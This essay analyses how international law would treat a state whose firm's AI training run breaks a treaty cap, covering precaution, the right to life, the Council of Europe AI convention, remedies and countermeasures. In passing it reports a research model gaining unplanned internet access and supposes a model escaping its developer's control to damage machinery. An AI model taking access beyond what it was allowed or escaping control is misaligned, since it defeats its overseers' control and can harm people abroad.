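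AI differs from seabed mining and space mostly in what a state would gain by accepting responsibility. The Area belongs to no state, so states could make sponsorship a condition of mining there. In the space negotiations, the United States accepted responsibility for its companies because the Soviet Union might otherwise have insisted on keeping them out of space. Firm F trains its models in State A, which needs no other country's consent to allow it. Trail Smelter is a closer precedent in this respect, since the plant was in Canada. Canada still agreed to pay, but it faced a documented complaint from a neighbour and the dispute had lasted for years. State A would probably want something of similar value in return for accepting responsibility, such as access to chips made abroad or the same commitment from State B.

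Even a regime that controls access can lose companies to countries outside it. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries had explored the seabed with Nauru and Tonga as sponsors, applied to the United States, which has not joined the convention, for a permit to mine there. A seabed miner still has to work where the minerals are, in an area the Authority can watch, but an AI company can train the same model in any country with enough chips and electricity.

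## What existing law already requires of states whose firms build dangerous AI

No treaty caps training runs today. Without the AI treaty, State B can complain about Firm F's completed run of 3 × 10^25 operations only if an existing rule obliged State A to control what Firm F does.

Three lawyers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong think that such a rule exists. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must already regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

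1. AI may cause a catastrophe, although scientists disagree about whether the danger is real.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle is general international law and applies beyond the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones and ones that private firms create.
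4. States must therefore pass and enforce laws on how firms develop AI.

### Precaution as a rule and as a guide

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the non-binding Rio Declaration on Environment and Development of 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Vanuatu's ambassador had made the same point in the climate negotiations a year earlier, when he said "the proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait for conclusive proof.

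Many environmental treaties contain the precautionary principle, and the European Union's courts have applied it to medicines and electronic cigarettes. But Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities against their own argument. In 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. A year later the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment.

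The International Court of Justice has since given precaution a more definite role. Its climate opinion, as circulated by the United Nations, lists precaution among the "guiding principles" for interpreting other rules, but says these principles are not standalone obligations within the climate treaties. In discussing the duty to prevent environmental harm, the Court also adopted the Seabed Disputes Chamber's view that a diligent state may not disregard plausible indications of risk. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, likewise treats precautionary measures as part of due diligence in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders.

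On this approach, precaution affects how much evidence a state may demand before it acts on a duty it already has. If State A has no duty to prevent AI harm, precaution probably does not create one. The second step of the argument therefore goes beyond what international courts have accepted. Outside environmental matters, precaution binds states mainly where a particular treaty or EU law requires it.

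Even if the principle were binding, it would be unclear how much it required. On the most demanding reading, Firm F would have to prove that its model was safe before State A could let it proceed. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, since developers hold most of the information about their models, but acknowledge that it lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay did not reverse the burden of proof in this way.

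On the weakest reading, precaution only permits a government to act early. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2001 that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That would help State A if it restricted large training runs and another country complained that the restriction harmed trade, but State B needs a rule that *requires* State A to impose the restriction.

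Critics of AI regulation object that precaution would sacrifice large and fairly certain benefits to avoid speculative harm. They rely on the American lawyer Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Sunstein accepts a version of the principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer about policy, but it does not show that governments have accepted that version as law.

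### The right to life

The third step has a firmer basis. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, protects the right to life. The treaty binds governments, not companies, but a government must also protect people from private threats. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, says states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life.

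The European Court of Human Rights has said that, for dangerous activities, this protection requires the state to regulate licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and to oblige those in charge to take practical safety measures. A regulator could apply that list to Firm F's data centre almost unchanged. The duty also does not depend on environmental law. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that human rights "are not limited to specific fields of activity".

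The Human Rights Committee also says that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. State A could therefore be in breach before any catastrophe, for leaving people exposed to the danger, whereas it would breach an ordinary duty to prevent an event only if the event happened.

It is hard to say how uncertain or distant a threat can be and still trigger a state's duty to act. In *Osman*, a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to identified people. Its later cases on dangerous activities are more generous to applicants, but they mostly involve dangers that somebody had already identified. In *Öneryıldız*, for example, experts had warned the authorities about methane at an Istanbul rubbish tip two years before a methane explosion there killed 39 people in 1993.

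Druzin and colleagues rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* to show that a threat need not be imminent. Torres Strait islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered this future threat, but in 2022 it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. It did find violations of the islanders' rights concerning their homes, families and culture. *Tătar v. Romania* also rested on the right to private and family life. There, the European Court invoked precaution against a state that had failed to assess industrial risks properly.

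These cases show that human rights bodies will consider uncertain and distant threats. But in these cases, no body found that a state had violated the right to life by failing to guard against a danger whose existence scientists dispute. A court would have to go further to accept the whole argument about AI, though it could do so without rejecting these decisions.

Another problem for State B is that its residents live outside State A. Each party to the Covenant undertakes to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that a state's jurisdiction is mainly territorial but can extend abroad, and it declined to say exactly when.

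Regional courts disagree about harm that starts in one country and reaches people in another. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity originated in its territory. Druzin and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to apply it to greenhouse gases. The court held that six young people in Portugal, who had complained about the emissions of many other European countries, were not within those countries' jurisdiction.

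State A's duty to regulate Firm F might therefore be clearer toward its own population than toward State B's. A good law would protect both, since a regulator can hardly make a model safe for one population without making it safe for the other.

### Harm that crosses a border

State B would prefer a rule that directly protects other states, such as the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction. But the International Court of Justice has formulated this duty in terms of the environment, so it would not cover a cyberattack on State B's banks.

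The Prevention Articles of the International Law Commission also protect people and property, but only from an activity's physical consequences. Suppose somebody in State B uses Firm F's model to design a virus that kills thousands of people. The deaths are physical harm, but State A would say that they resulted from the murderer's decision, not from the physical consequences of training the model. Its case would be somewhat weaker if the model escaped Firm F's control and damaged machinery in State B, because no criminal would have intervened between the firm's activity and the damage. Even then, State A could point out that only data had crossed the border. The *Corfu Channel* rule against a state knowingly allowing harmful use of its territory requires no physical link, but it suits complaints about how people use a model better than complaints about training.

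Legal scholars have begun to adapt these rules to AI. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023), for example, examines the use of AI under due diligence obligations. Work on compensation is even less developed. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), research on responsible AI has made progress on preventing harm but has neglected who should pay afterwards, especially when the harm crosses borders.

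### How foreseeable the danger is

Whichever duty applies, State A can no longer convincingly argue in general terms that it could not have foreseen a catastrophe. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. China's representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit called AI technologies "uncertain" and "unexplainable", and the UN Secretary-General spoke of an "existential threat" in January 2024.

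By 2026 the warnings had also become more specific. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes a March report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which found that AI was already changing chemical research and could make harmful chemicals easier to design. Anthropic, an American AI developer, advertised a job managing its policy on chemical weapons and explosives. In September OpenAI had to pause training after a research model gained limited internet access. A government that hosts such companies and follows the news has the "plausible indications" of risk that the climate opinion mentions.

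State A may also have to look for more information. The International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to judge how probable and serious a harm is. If that requirement extends to AI, State A could not use its failure to commission research as an excuse for not knowing the risk.

But a state can foresee that AI could be dangerous without foreseeing that Firm F's run would be. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1, whose weights it released to the public in 2024. Firm F's run is smaller, and State A could fairly say that models of this size have been in wide use for years without a catastrophe.

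State B could answer that training methods improve, so the same amount of computation now produces a more capable model. That is true, but the argument then depends on what the model can do. Without a treaty, exceeding 10^24 operations is not evidence of a breach or of a dangerous capability. State B would have a much stronger case if it could show that Firm F's own tests had found the model able to help make a nerve agent, and that State A had seen the results or should have asked for them.

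### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One treaty on AI exists, a framework convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention's general aim is to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no cap on training runs, and Druzin and colleagues criticise it for not specifically addressing the risk of extinction.

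Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the obligations in Chapters II to VI to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

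The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway declared it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, and that Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. The European Union declared that it would apply the chapters through its AI Act to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there.

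Neither choice makes a company's conduct the state's own, whereas Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty arguably does. If a Norwegian firm ignored the convention's principles, Norway would answer for any failure in its own laws or supervision. The choice affects how easily another party can prove such a failure. That party could compare Norway's law with the chapters one obligation at a time, for instance by checking whether it requires companies to assess the risks of their systems. Ukraine has promised unspecified measures, so a critic would have to show that they were inappropriate or contrary to the convention's purpose. Ukraine might argue that guidance and voluntary codes were enough.

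Even the more demanding option is imprecise. The convention's explanatory report says that the drafters deliberately wrote the principles "at a high level of generality". Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban only on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The EU's choice is easier to check because the AI Act is detailed. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its provider to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). If Firm F sold its model in the EU, it would have to meet these requirements, but the Act would not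 forbid a training run of that size. Because the EU is an international organisation, not a state, separate rules govern its responsibility for any breach.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although other international law still governs those activities. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

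The last exclusion would probably cover the over-limit run, because nobody outside Firm F can use the model while it is being trained. State B might argue that training becomes risky testing if the model can reach the internet, as OpenAI's research model did in September. If Firm F keeps the model well isolated, the convention barely applies until release, however large the run.

The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. It had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more ratifications had arrived in early December, the convention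 could not have taken effect before April 2027.

### The weapons treaties

Existing weapons law covers some of the worst uses of an AI model. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, State A must have a law that punishes Firm F for knowingly helping a customer produce sarin. Neither bans training a general-purpose model that someone unknown to Firm F might later use to make it.

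The OPCW, which oversees the chemical convention, has 193 member states and its own inspectors. But as Sofi points out, it cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review. It also cannot make the company disclose what its testers found when they tried to misuse a model, or consult the OPCW before releasing a new version. Governments gave the OPCW rights to inspect chemicals and the places that make or store them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a comparable role for nuclear material, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

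State A could fill part of this gap by itself, by legally requiring Firm F to send the OPCW its evaluations of whether its models can help make chemical weapons. Governments have required much less so far. Sofi notes that California and the EU require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, and that New York will impose similar duties in 2027, but that none of these laws specifically addresses weapons evaluations.

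Developers have become more cautious about binding themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate, arguing that such promises do not work unless competitors make them too. State A could not meet a duty to supervise by citing a policy that the company can rewrite.

### The over-limit run without an AI treaty

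State A would probably owe State B nothing for the run itself. No existing rule forbids a state from letting a firm use 3 × 10^25 operations. The run harms nobody in State B, and State A is not responsible for Firm F merely because the firm is based there.

State B would have a better complaint if State A had no AI regulation. State B could argue that the right to life, read together with the precautionary principle, obliges State A at least to assess the danger and require basic safeguards. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but a court would have to extend the existing cases to adopt it. The obligation would also be fairly easy to meet. If State A required developers to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and let a regulator inspect them, it could allow runs thirty times as large as Firm F's and still have a good defence.

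State B might at least ask State A for information about the risks of Firm F's model, citing a 2001 order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate over a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, because "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about its risks. But the tribunal was applying rules on the marine environment that both states had accepted, and State A could reply that it had never promised to share anything about AI.

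State A's duties would change if it learned of a particular danger. Suppose State B showed State A credible evidence that criminals had stolen Firm F's model and were using servers in State A to attack hospitals in State B. State A would then know that people were using its territory to violate another state's rights, and under *Corfu Channel* it would have to take reasonable steps to stop them. It would owe that duty even if Firm F had trained the model with fewer than 10^24 operations.

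## Which states answer, to whom, and with what consequences

So far, State B has had only one government to blame for the over-limit run. Suppose the treaty's cap is in force and Firm F, still incorporated in State A, rents a data centre in State C for its run of 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm's engineers start the run from State A, and an investment fund in State D owns most of the firm's shares. The governments of States A, C and D could each tell State B to complain to one of the others.

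### Territory, nationality and control

State C can stop the run most directly because the chips are on its territory. Its inspectors can enter the building, and its courts can order the operator to cut the power.

State A's link to the run is Firm F's nationality. A state may make laws for its own companies' conduct abroad, but it cannot enforce them on another country's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. State A therefore cannot inspect the data centre. It can still forbid Firm F to exceed the cap anywhere, demand records from the firm's headquarters, and fine the firm or prosecute its managers.

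State D's link, control through shares, is the weakest. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice would not let Belgium sue Spain over the losses of a company that Belgians largely owned, because the company was incorporated in Canada. The case concerned which state may protect a company, but a tribunal deciding which state must supervise one would probably also start from where it was incorporated. The seabed convention does give duties to the state whose nationals control a miner, but only because its text expressly includes them.

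The treaty's wording determines which of these links matters. If each party must prevent runs "in its territory", only State C has a duty, and if State C has not joined the treaty, no state does. "Under its jurisdiction" is better for State B, because a state's jurisdiction can rest on nationality as well as territory, but State A would argue that the phrase means only the places a state governs. A clause that covered both runs on a party's territory and runs by its companies anywhere would avoid this dispute.

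With such a clause, State A and State C would both have to act. Each might leave the work to the other, but that would not be a defence. Under the basic rule, which the International Law Commission calls "independent responsibility", each state answers for its own conduct under its own obligations. Due diligence would have required State A to ask Firm F about its runs abroad, and State C to know who was renting ten thousand chips.

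### Helping another state to break the treaty

State B might also accuse State C of complicity. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it helps another state commit a wrongful act. State C would have to help State A breach State A's own obligation, for instance by supplying false meter readings so that State A could report that its firms had kept to the cap. Selling Firm F cheap electricity is not enough, because Firm F is not a state.

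The International Law Commission sets three further conditions. State C must know the circumstances that make State A's conduct wrongful. It must intend its help to facilitate the breach, and the help must contribute significantly, though it need not be essential. The conduct must also be unlawful if State C did it itself. If State C never joined the treaty, it can help State A break the cap without incurring responsibility under Article 16.

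In April 1986, American aircraft used British air bases to bomb Libya, and Libya held the United Kingdom partly responsible. The United Kingdom answered that the raid was lawful self-defence. State C could likewise defend itself by denying that State A had broken the treaty.

### When two states are at fault

Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, as State A and State C would be if they ran a joint laboratory that exceeded the cap. State B could then claim its whole loss from either state, but could not recover it twice, and the state that paid could ask the other for a contribution. In 1989 the Pacific island of Nauru sued Australia over phosphate mining under an administration Australia had shared with the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Australia settled for A$107 million, and the other two governments later paid Australia A$12 million each.

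In the variant with the rented data centre, however, State A and State C each commit a separate wrong, A by failing to supervise its company and C by failing to supervise its territory. Suppose both failures helped cause $100 million of damage in State B. Under the International Court of Justice's *Armed activities (judgment)* (2022), which decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) after a war there, one wrongdoer may have to pay for everything in some situations, while in others the court should divide the loss between them.

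State B would much prefer the first solution. If a court made State A responsible for 60% and State C for 40%, but State C had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, State B would recover $60 million from State A and probably nothing from State C. It is still unclear how courts should choose between the two solutions or calculate shares. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that responsibility may have to be divided among many states, but according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026), the court left others to find a workable method.

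### Who may complain

A state damaged by a breach can complain about it. An over-limit run by itself damages nobody, so State B needs another ground for complaint.

Article 42 treats a state as injured if the obligation was owed to it individually, as under a treaty between two states. It also treats a state as injured if the obligation was owed to a group and the breach specially affected that state, or if the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties with respect to their own further performance. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind for the last case, since each party gives up its weapons only because the others do.

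A cap on training runs resembles a disarmament treaty in this respect. State B restrains its own companies on the understanding that State A will restrain Firm F, and each over-limit run in State A increases the disadvantage State B accepts by holding back. State A would reply that one run by one company does not "radically" change any state's position, and that is a fair answer if it promptly punishes Firm F. If it leaves the run unpunished and others follow, every other party could reasonably claim to be injured.

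Under Article 48, a party that is not injured may still complain of a breach if the obligation protects a common interest of the parties. Lawyers call such an obligation *erga omnes partes*, meaning "owed to all parties". The complaining state may demand that the breach stop and not happen again. It may also ask for reparation, but only for the benefit of the injured state or the people harmed.

The Gambia's case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention shows that a state can sue over a treaty breach that did not injure it. The Gambia, in West Africa, claimed no damage of its own from the persecution of the Rohingya. Myanmar argued that if any state could sue, it was Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. But Bangladesh had opted out of the clause giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. In July 2022 the Court held, with Judge Xue of China dissenting,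 that every party to the convention has a common interest in preventing genocide and may sue another party without showing a special interest. The ruling allowed the case to go on to the November 2026 judgment against Myanmar.

An AI treaty would not automatically create obligations of this kind. The Court inferred the common interest from the humanitarian purpose of the Genocide Convention, and State A could describe a cap on computing as a commercial bargain. The climate opinion helps State B somewhat, because the Court also treated duties to protect the climate as a concern of every state. A preamble that described large training runs as a danger to all the parties would probably be enough to establish a common interest. This would matter most to small states, which may have no AI companies and no provable loss but have as much reason as any other state to fear a catastrophe.

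### Stopping the breach and preventing another

Under Article 30, State A must end a wrongful act that is still going on. Here that means halting the over-limit run, so the remedy helps only a government that learns of the run before it ends. State A's breach does not release it from the cap.

State A must also offer assurances and guarantees against repetition if the circumstances require them. In 2001 the International Court of Justice considered Germany's request for such assurances from the United States. Arizona had executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom officials had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The United States had apologised and described a large programme to train its police and prosecutors. The Court accepted the programme as a sufficient general assurance, but held that an apology would not be enough if the United States again failed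 to notify Germans who then received severe sentences.

After an over-limit run, useful guarantees would include a permit requirement, automatic measurement and a right for foreign experts to check both. These may help State B more than anything State A could do about the completed run. But the Articles do not specify when circumstances require guarantees, and courts have been cautious about ordering specific domestic reforms. State B would have a stronger claim to guarantees if State A had let several firms exceed the cap than if it had been deceived once.

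### What restitution means for a trained model

State A owes full reparation for any injury its breach has caused. Reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction, alone or together. Under Article 35, restitution comes first, and it means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act. The model did not exist before the over-limit run, so restitution would presumably require State A to have Firm F delete it.

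If Firm F has already published the model's weights, deleting them will not restore anything, because strangers will keep their copies. Restitution is materially impossible, so Article 35 does not require it. If Firm F has kept the weights to itself, deletion is possible but hard to verify, because an employee could carry a copy out of the building on a single drive. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took slightly more computation than Firm F's run, has 405 billion parameters and occupies roughly 800 gigabytes in its usual format.

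Firm F's engineers would also still know which data and methods worked. The firm might have used the model's answers to train a smaller model, which could have many of the same abilities while taking fewer than 10^24 operations to train. An order covering only the original weights would leave the smaller model in use, even though much of its value came from the breach. The US Federal Trade Commission dealt with a simpler version of this problem in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete certain pictures and data, along with face recognition models developed with its users' pictures.

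Article 35 also excuses a state from restitution if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to order the Finnish company's mill dismantled. The Court refused because Uruguay had broken only procedural duties. State A could argue that destroying a model worth billions would be excessive if State A had only failed to notify the other parties of a training run. That argument is much weaker if State A broke the cap. Deletion is the only remedy that removes what the breach produced. If firms could keep their over-limit models, exceeding the cap would only mean having to pay.

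State A could not refuse to have the model deleted merely because its constitution protects Firm F's property. Under Article 32, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify withholding reparation, so State A might have to compensate Firm F. A tribunal might also accept something short of deletion, such as keeping the weights sealed under international supervision. That would preserve a model with real medical uses until the parties agreed on what to do with it, but the weights would need better security than Firm F gave them.

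### Compensation and satisfaction

Compensation under Article 36 covers damage that a court can assess in money. The over-limit run may have caused State B no such damage beyond what it spent on discovering the run, but a court could still award a modest sum for that. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 over unlawful work in a border wetland, including part of what Costa Rica had spent on satellite images and flights to monitor the area.

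Where money is not suitable, Article 37 provides for satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. A court's finding of a breach can also count as satisfaction. State B might care more about an official admission than a small payment, since an admission would make it harder for State A to deny later breaches. But satisfaction may not humiliate the responsible state, and a tribunal may not use reparation as punishment. The International Court of Justice repeated in 2022 that reparation is compensatory, even in a case where it had found massive violations of human rights. State B therefore cannot ask for a sum large enough to deter the next government.

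### Causation when the wrong is an omission

If somebody later uses Firm F's model to attack hospitals in State B, State B must show what the International Court of Justice calls a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between State A's wrongful act and the damage to get compensation from State A. This is difficult when the wrongful act was a failure to supervise, because State B must prove what would have happened if State A had hired competent inspectors.

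In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court found Serbia in breach without proof that Serbia could have stopped the massacre at Srebrenica. It awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that action by Serbia would have prevented the massacre, and it treated the finding of breach as satisfaction.

The later case between the DRC and Uganda turned out differently for Ituri, a north-eastern district of the DRC that Uganda occupied. Uganda's army fought unlawfully in the DRC from August 1998 until June 2003. In 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible both for its own soldiers' abuses and for failing to restrain other armed groups in Ituri. The two governments could not agree on what Uganda should pay, so the DRC went back to the Court.

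In the 2022 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Uganda, as the occupying power in Ituri, had to pay for damage by rebel groups there unless it proved that its own failure to meet its duties as occupier had not caused the particular injury. Uganda cited *Bosnian Genocide* and argued that the groups would have done the damage anyway. The Court answered that the earlier case concerned only the Genocide Convention and did not involve an occupation.

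Outside Ituri, Uganda had no such duty to restrain rebels, so it owed nothing for the acts of groups it did not control. But it had unlawfully supported one of them, the Congo Liberation Movement, so for that group's acts the Court asked in each instance whether the support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of the injury.

At the hearings the DRC claimed at least $11.3 billion in compensation, about half of it for damage to its economy as a whole. Some of its figures were very rough. It reached 180,000 civilian deaths by rounding one estimate of excess deaths up to four million, dividing by ten out of caution, and multiplying by 0.45 as Uganda's share of responsibility. The Court found that the 45% had "no basis in law or in fact", but it did not require a name and address for every victim. It said that in cases of mass injury with poor records, a court may exceptionally award a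 global sum within the range the evidence suggests.

That sum was $325 million, less than 3% of the claim. According to Panafrican News Agency's *ICC orders Uganda to pay $325 million reparation to DR Congo*, it comprised $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for damage to natural resources, with nothing for damage to the wider economy. Uganda was to pay in five annual instalments, the last due on 1 September 2026, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

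State B would probably have to prove each causal link itself: that proper supervision would have stopped the run, that the attackers used Firm F's model, and that they could not have done the same damage with another one. The last link could defeat the claim if similar models are freely available. The Ituri rule probably would not shift the burden of proof to State A. Like an occupier, State A governs the place where the failure happened and holds most of the evidence, but the Court derived the rule from occupation, and it held in *Corfu Channel* that control of territory alone does not shift the burden. Treaty drafters could shift it by presuming that damage by an over-limit model results from the failure to stop its training, leaving State A to prove otherwise.

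### The Commission's new work on compensation

The International Law Commission is now examining compensation in more detail than it did in 2001, when it wrote a single article on the subject. Mārtiņš Paparinskis, the special rapporteur, submitted a first report in March 2026, and members debated it in July. Mario Oyarzábal, the Argentine member, argued that compensation has to fit the obligation that was broken (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, 2026). If so, a rule that works when a state seizes a factory may not work when it fails to supervise a computer. Courts variously describe the causal link between breach and harm as "direct", "foreseeable" or "proximate", and Oyarzábal would rather explain how these factors relate than choose one label.

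Article 48 appears to allow a state that has suffered no injury to claim compensation on behalf of one that has, but this is also unsettled. According to Oyarzábal, it is among the open questions in the outline for a separate topic on obligations owed to all parties, which the Commission has placed on its long-term programme. Another is whether compensation remains available after another state has complained but asked only that the breach stop. For example, if State D demanded only an end to the run, State A might argue that State D had settled the matter for everyone.

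Oyarzábal supports a safeguard against awards so large that they cripple a state, partly because the risk of paying them can discourage governments from regulating in the public interest. This danger is greatest in arbitration brought by foreign investors. If State C enforced the cap by shutting down Firm F's run, Firm F might claim under an investment treaty between States A and C that State C had destroyed its investment. Interest can add to the risk by enlarging the award. Costa Rica took a property worth $4.15 million and was ordered 22 years later to pay about $16 million. An AI treaty could reduce the danger by providing that parties owe investors nothing for enforcing the cap in good faith.

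### Countermeasures

If State A refuses to stop or repair its breach, State B may take countermeasures, which are acts without force that would be unlawful if not for State A's breach. For example, if a separate agreement obliged State B to sell State A chip-making equipment, State B could suspend deliveries until State A complied. If no agreement required the sales, State B could stop them anyway, because unfriendly acts are lawful unless a rule forbids them.

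Articles 49 to 53 limit countermeasures in several ways:

- State B may aim them only at the state responsible for the breach, and only to bring it back into compliance.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- State B must first call on State A to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights.
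- They must end once State A has complied, and State B must suspend them if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

Proportionality is hard to judge when the injury is a risk. When Hungary abandoned its joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the Danube's water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had been in breach, but that taking control of a shared river was a disproportionate response. If State B banned all trade with State A over one run, State A could likewise argue that the ban was disproportionate. And if a tribunal later finds that State A was not in breach, perhaps because Firm F deceived a careful regulator, State B will itself have acted wrongfully by suspending deliveries.

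State B would probably be acting unlawfully if it sabotaged the data centre with a cyber operation or let its own companies exceed the cap. The data centre is in State C, so unless State C is also in breach, the sabotage would wrong a state that had done nothing to State B. An operation that destroyed the building might also count as a use of force. Letting its own companies exceed the cap would wrong every party that had kept to the treaty, because State B owes compliance with the cap to all parties.

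Article 54 leaves open whether uninjured parties may take countermeasures, because the Commission found too little state practice in 2001 to settle the question. State B therefore has a strong reason to show that it is itself injured and not merely a party with an interest in the cap.

### Suspending the treaty

State B may also want to stop performing the AI treaty itself. The International Law Commission left this question to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which permits it after a material breach. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The cap is surely essential to a treaty that limits training runs, so State A's breach would be material if the run were its own act. If State A had only failed to inspect one firm, it could argue that the duty it broke was not essential.

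After a material breach, the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and State A or among all parties. A specially affected party can suspend it between itself and State A. If the treaty is of the mutual kind, where one party's breach radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend it entirely for itself. This would let State B release its own companies from the cap, which it could not do through countermeasures. But if several parties did this, a single run by Firm F could end the treaty.

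Timing also limits how a state can respond to a breach. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the Danube treaty, five months before the diversion that put Czechoslovakia in breach, and the International Court of Justice held that the announcement was premature. Under the Vienna Convention, a state must also give at least three months' notice before acting, except in cases of special urgency. If State B gave notice on the first day of Firm F's run, the run would finish a few days before the notice period ended.

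### Proof and the need for a court

In general, the party that alleges a fact has to prove it. The International Court of Justice applies this rule flexibly where the other side is better placed to establish the facts, but it will not automatically presume that missing evidence would have helped the claimant. It prefers evidence from the time of the events and from people with direct knowledge of them, gives special weight to admissions against a state's own interest, and is wary of material prepared for the case. A letter in which State A's regulator acknowledged the run would therefore carry more weight than a long analysis by State B's intelligence service. The Court also requires stronger proof of a breach than of the extent of the resulting damage.

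State B first needs a court that can hear the case, and no international court has automatic power over states. A state can consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in a treaty clause, by a general declaration or for a single dispute. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made general declarations, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for taking disputes to the Court only if both sides agree. An AI treaty that copied this clause would let State A refuse to go to the Court after the breach.

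The DRC, for example, could obtain a ruling on its claims against Uganda but not Rwanda, even though Rwanda had also sent troops and had fought Uganda in the Congolese city of Kisangani. The Court had no jurisdiction over the DRC's case against Rwanda.

State A's lack of consent could also protect State C. Under a principle from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of a state that is not before it. The Court could not find that State C had helped State A break the treaty without first finding that State A had broken it, so the complicity claim would fail even if State C had consented. State B could still sue State C for neglecting its own data centres, since that breach does not depend on State A's.

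### Whether any of this deters a powerful state

In November 2026, the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog published a symposium on whether the law of state responsibility still works as a system of accountability. The introduction, *State Responsibility in Crisis* (Allinson 2026), argues that the rules grew out of disputes in which one identifiable state had injured another, whereas many of today's wrongs involve several states, private contractors and AI-supported systems. Firm F's run in State C is a small example. *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations* (Friškovec 2026) reports that the contributors disagreed about how serious the problem is, and that some were fairly optimistic. The drafters of a new treaty could partly avoid several of the faults the contributors discussed, such as vague obligations and unclear rules on causation.

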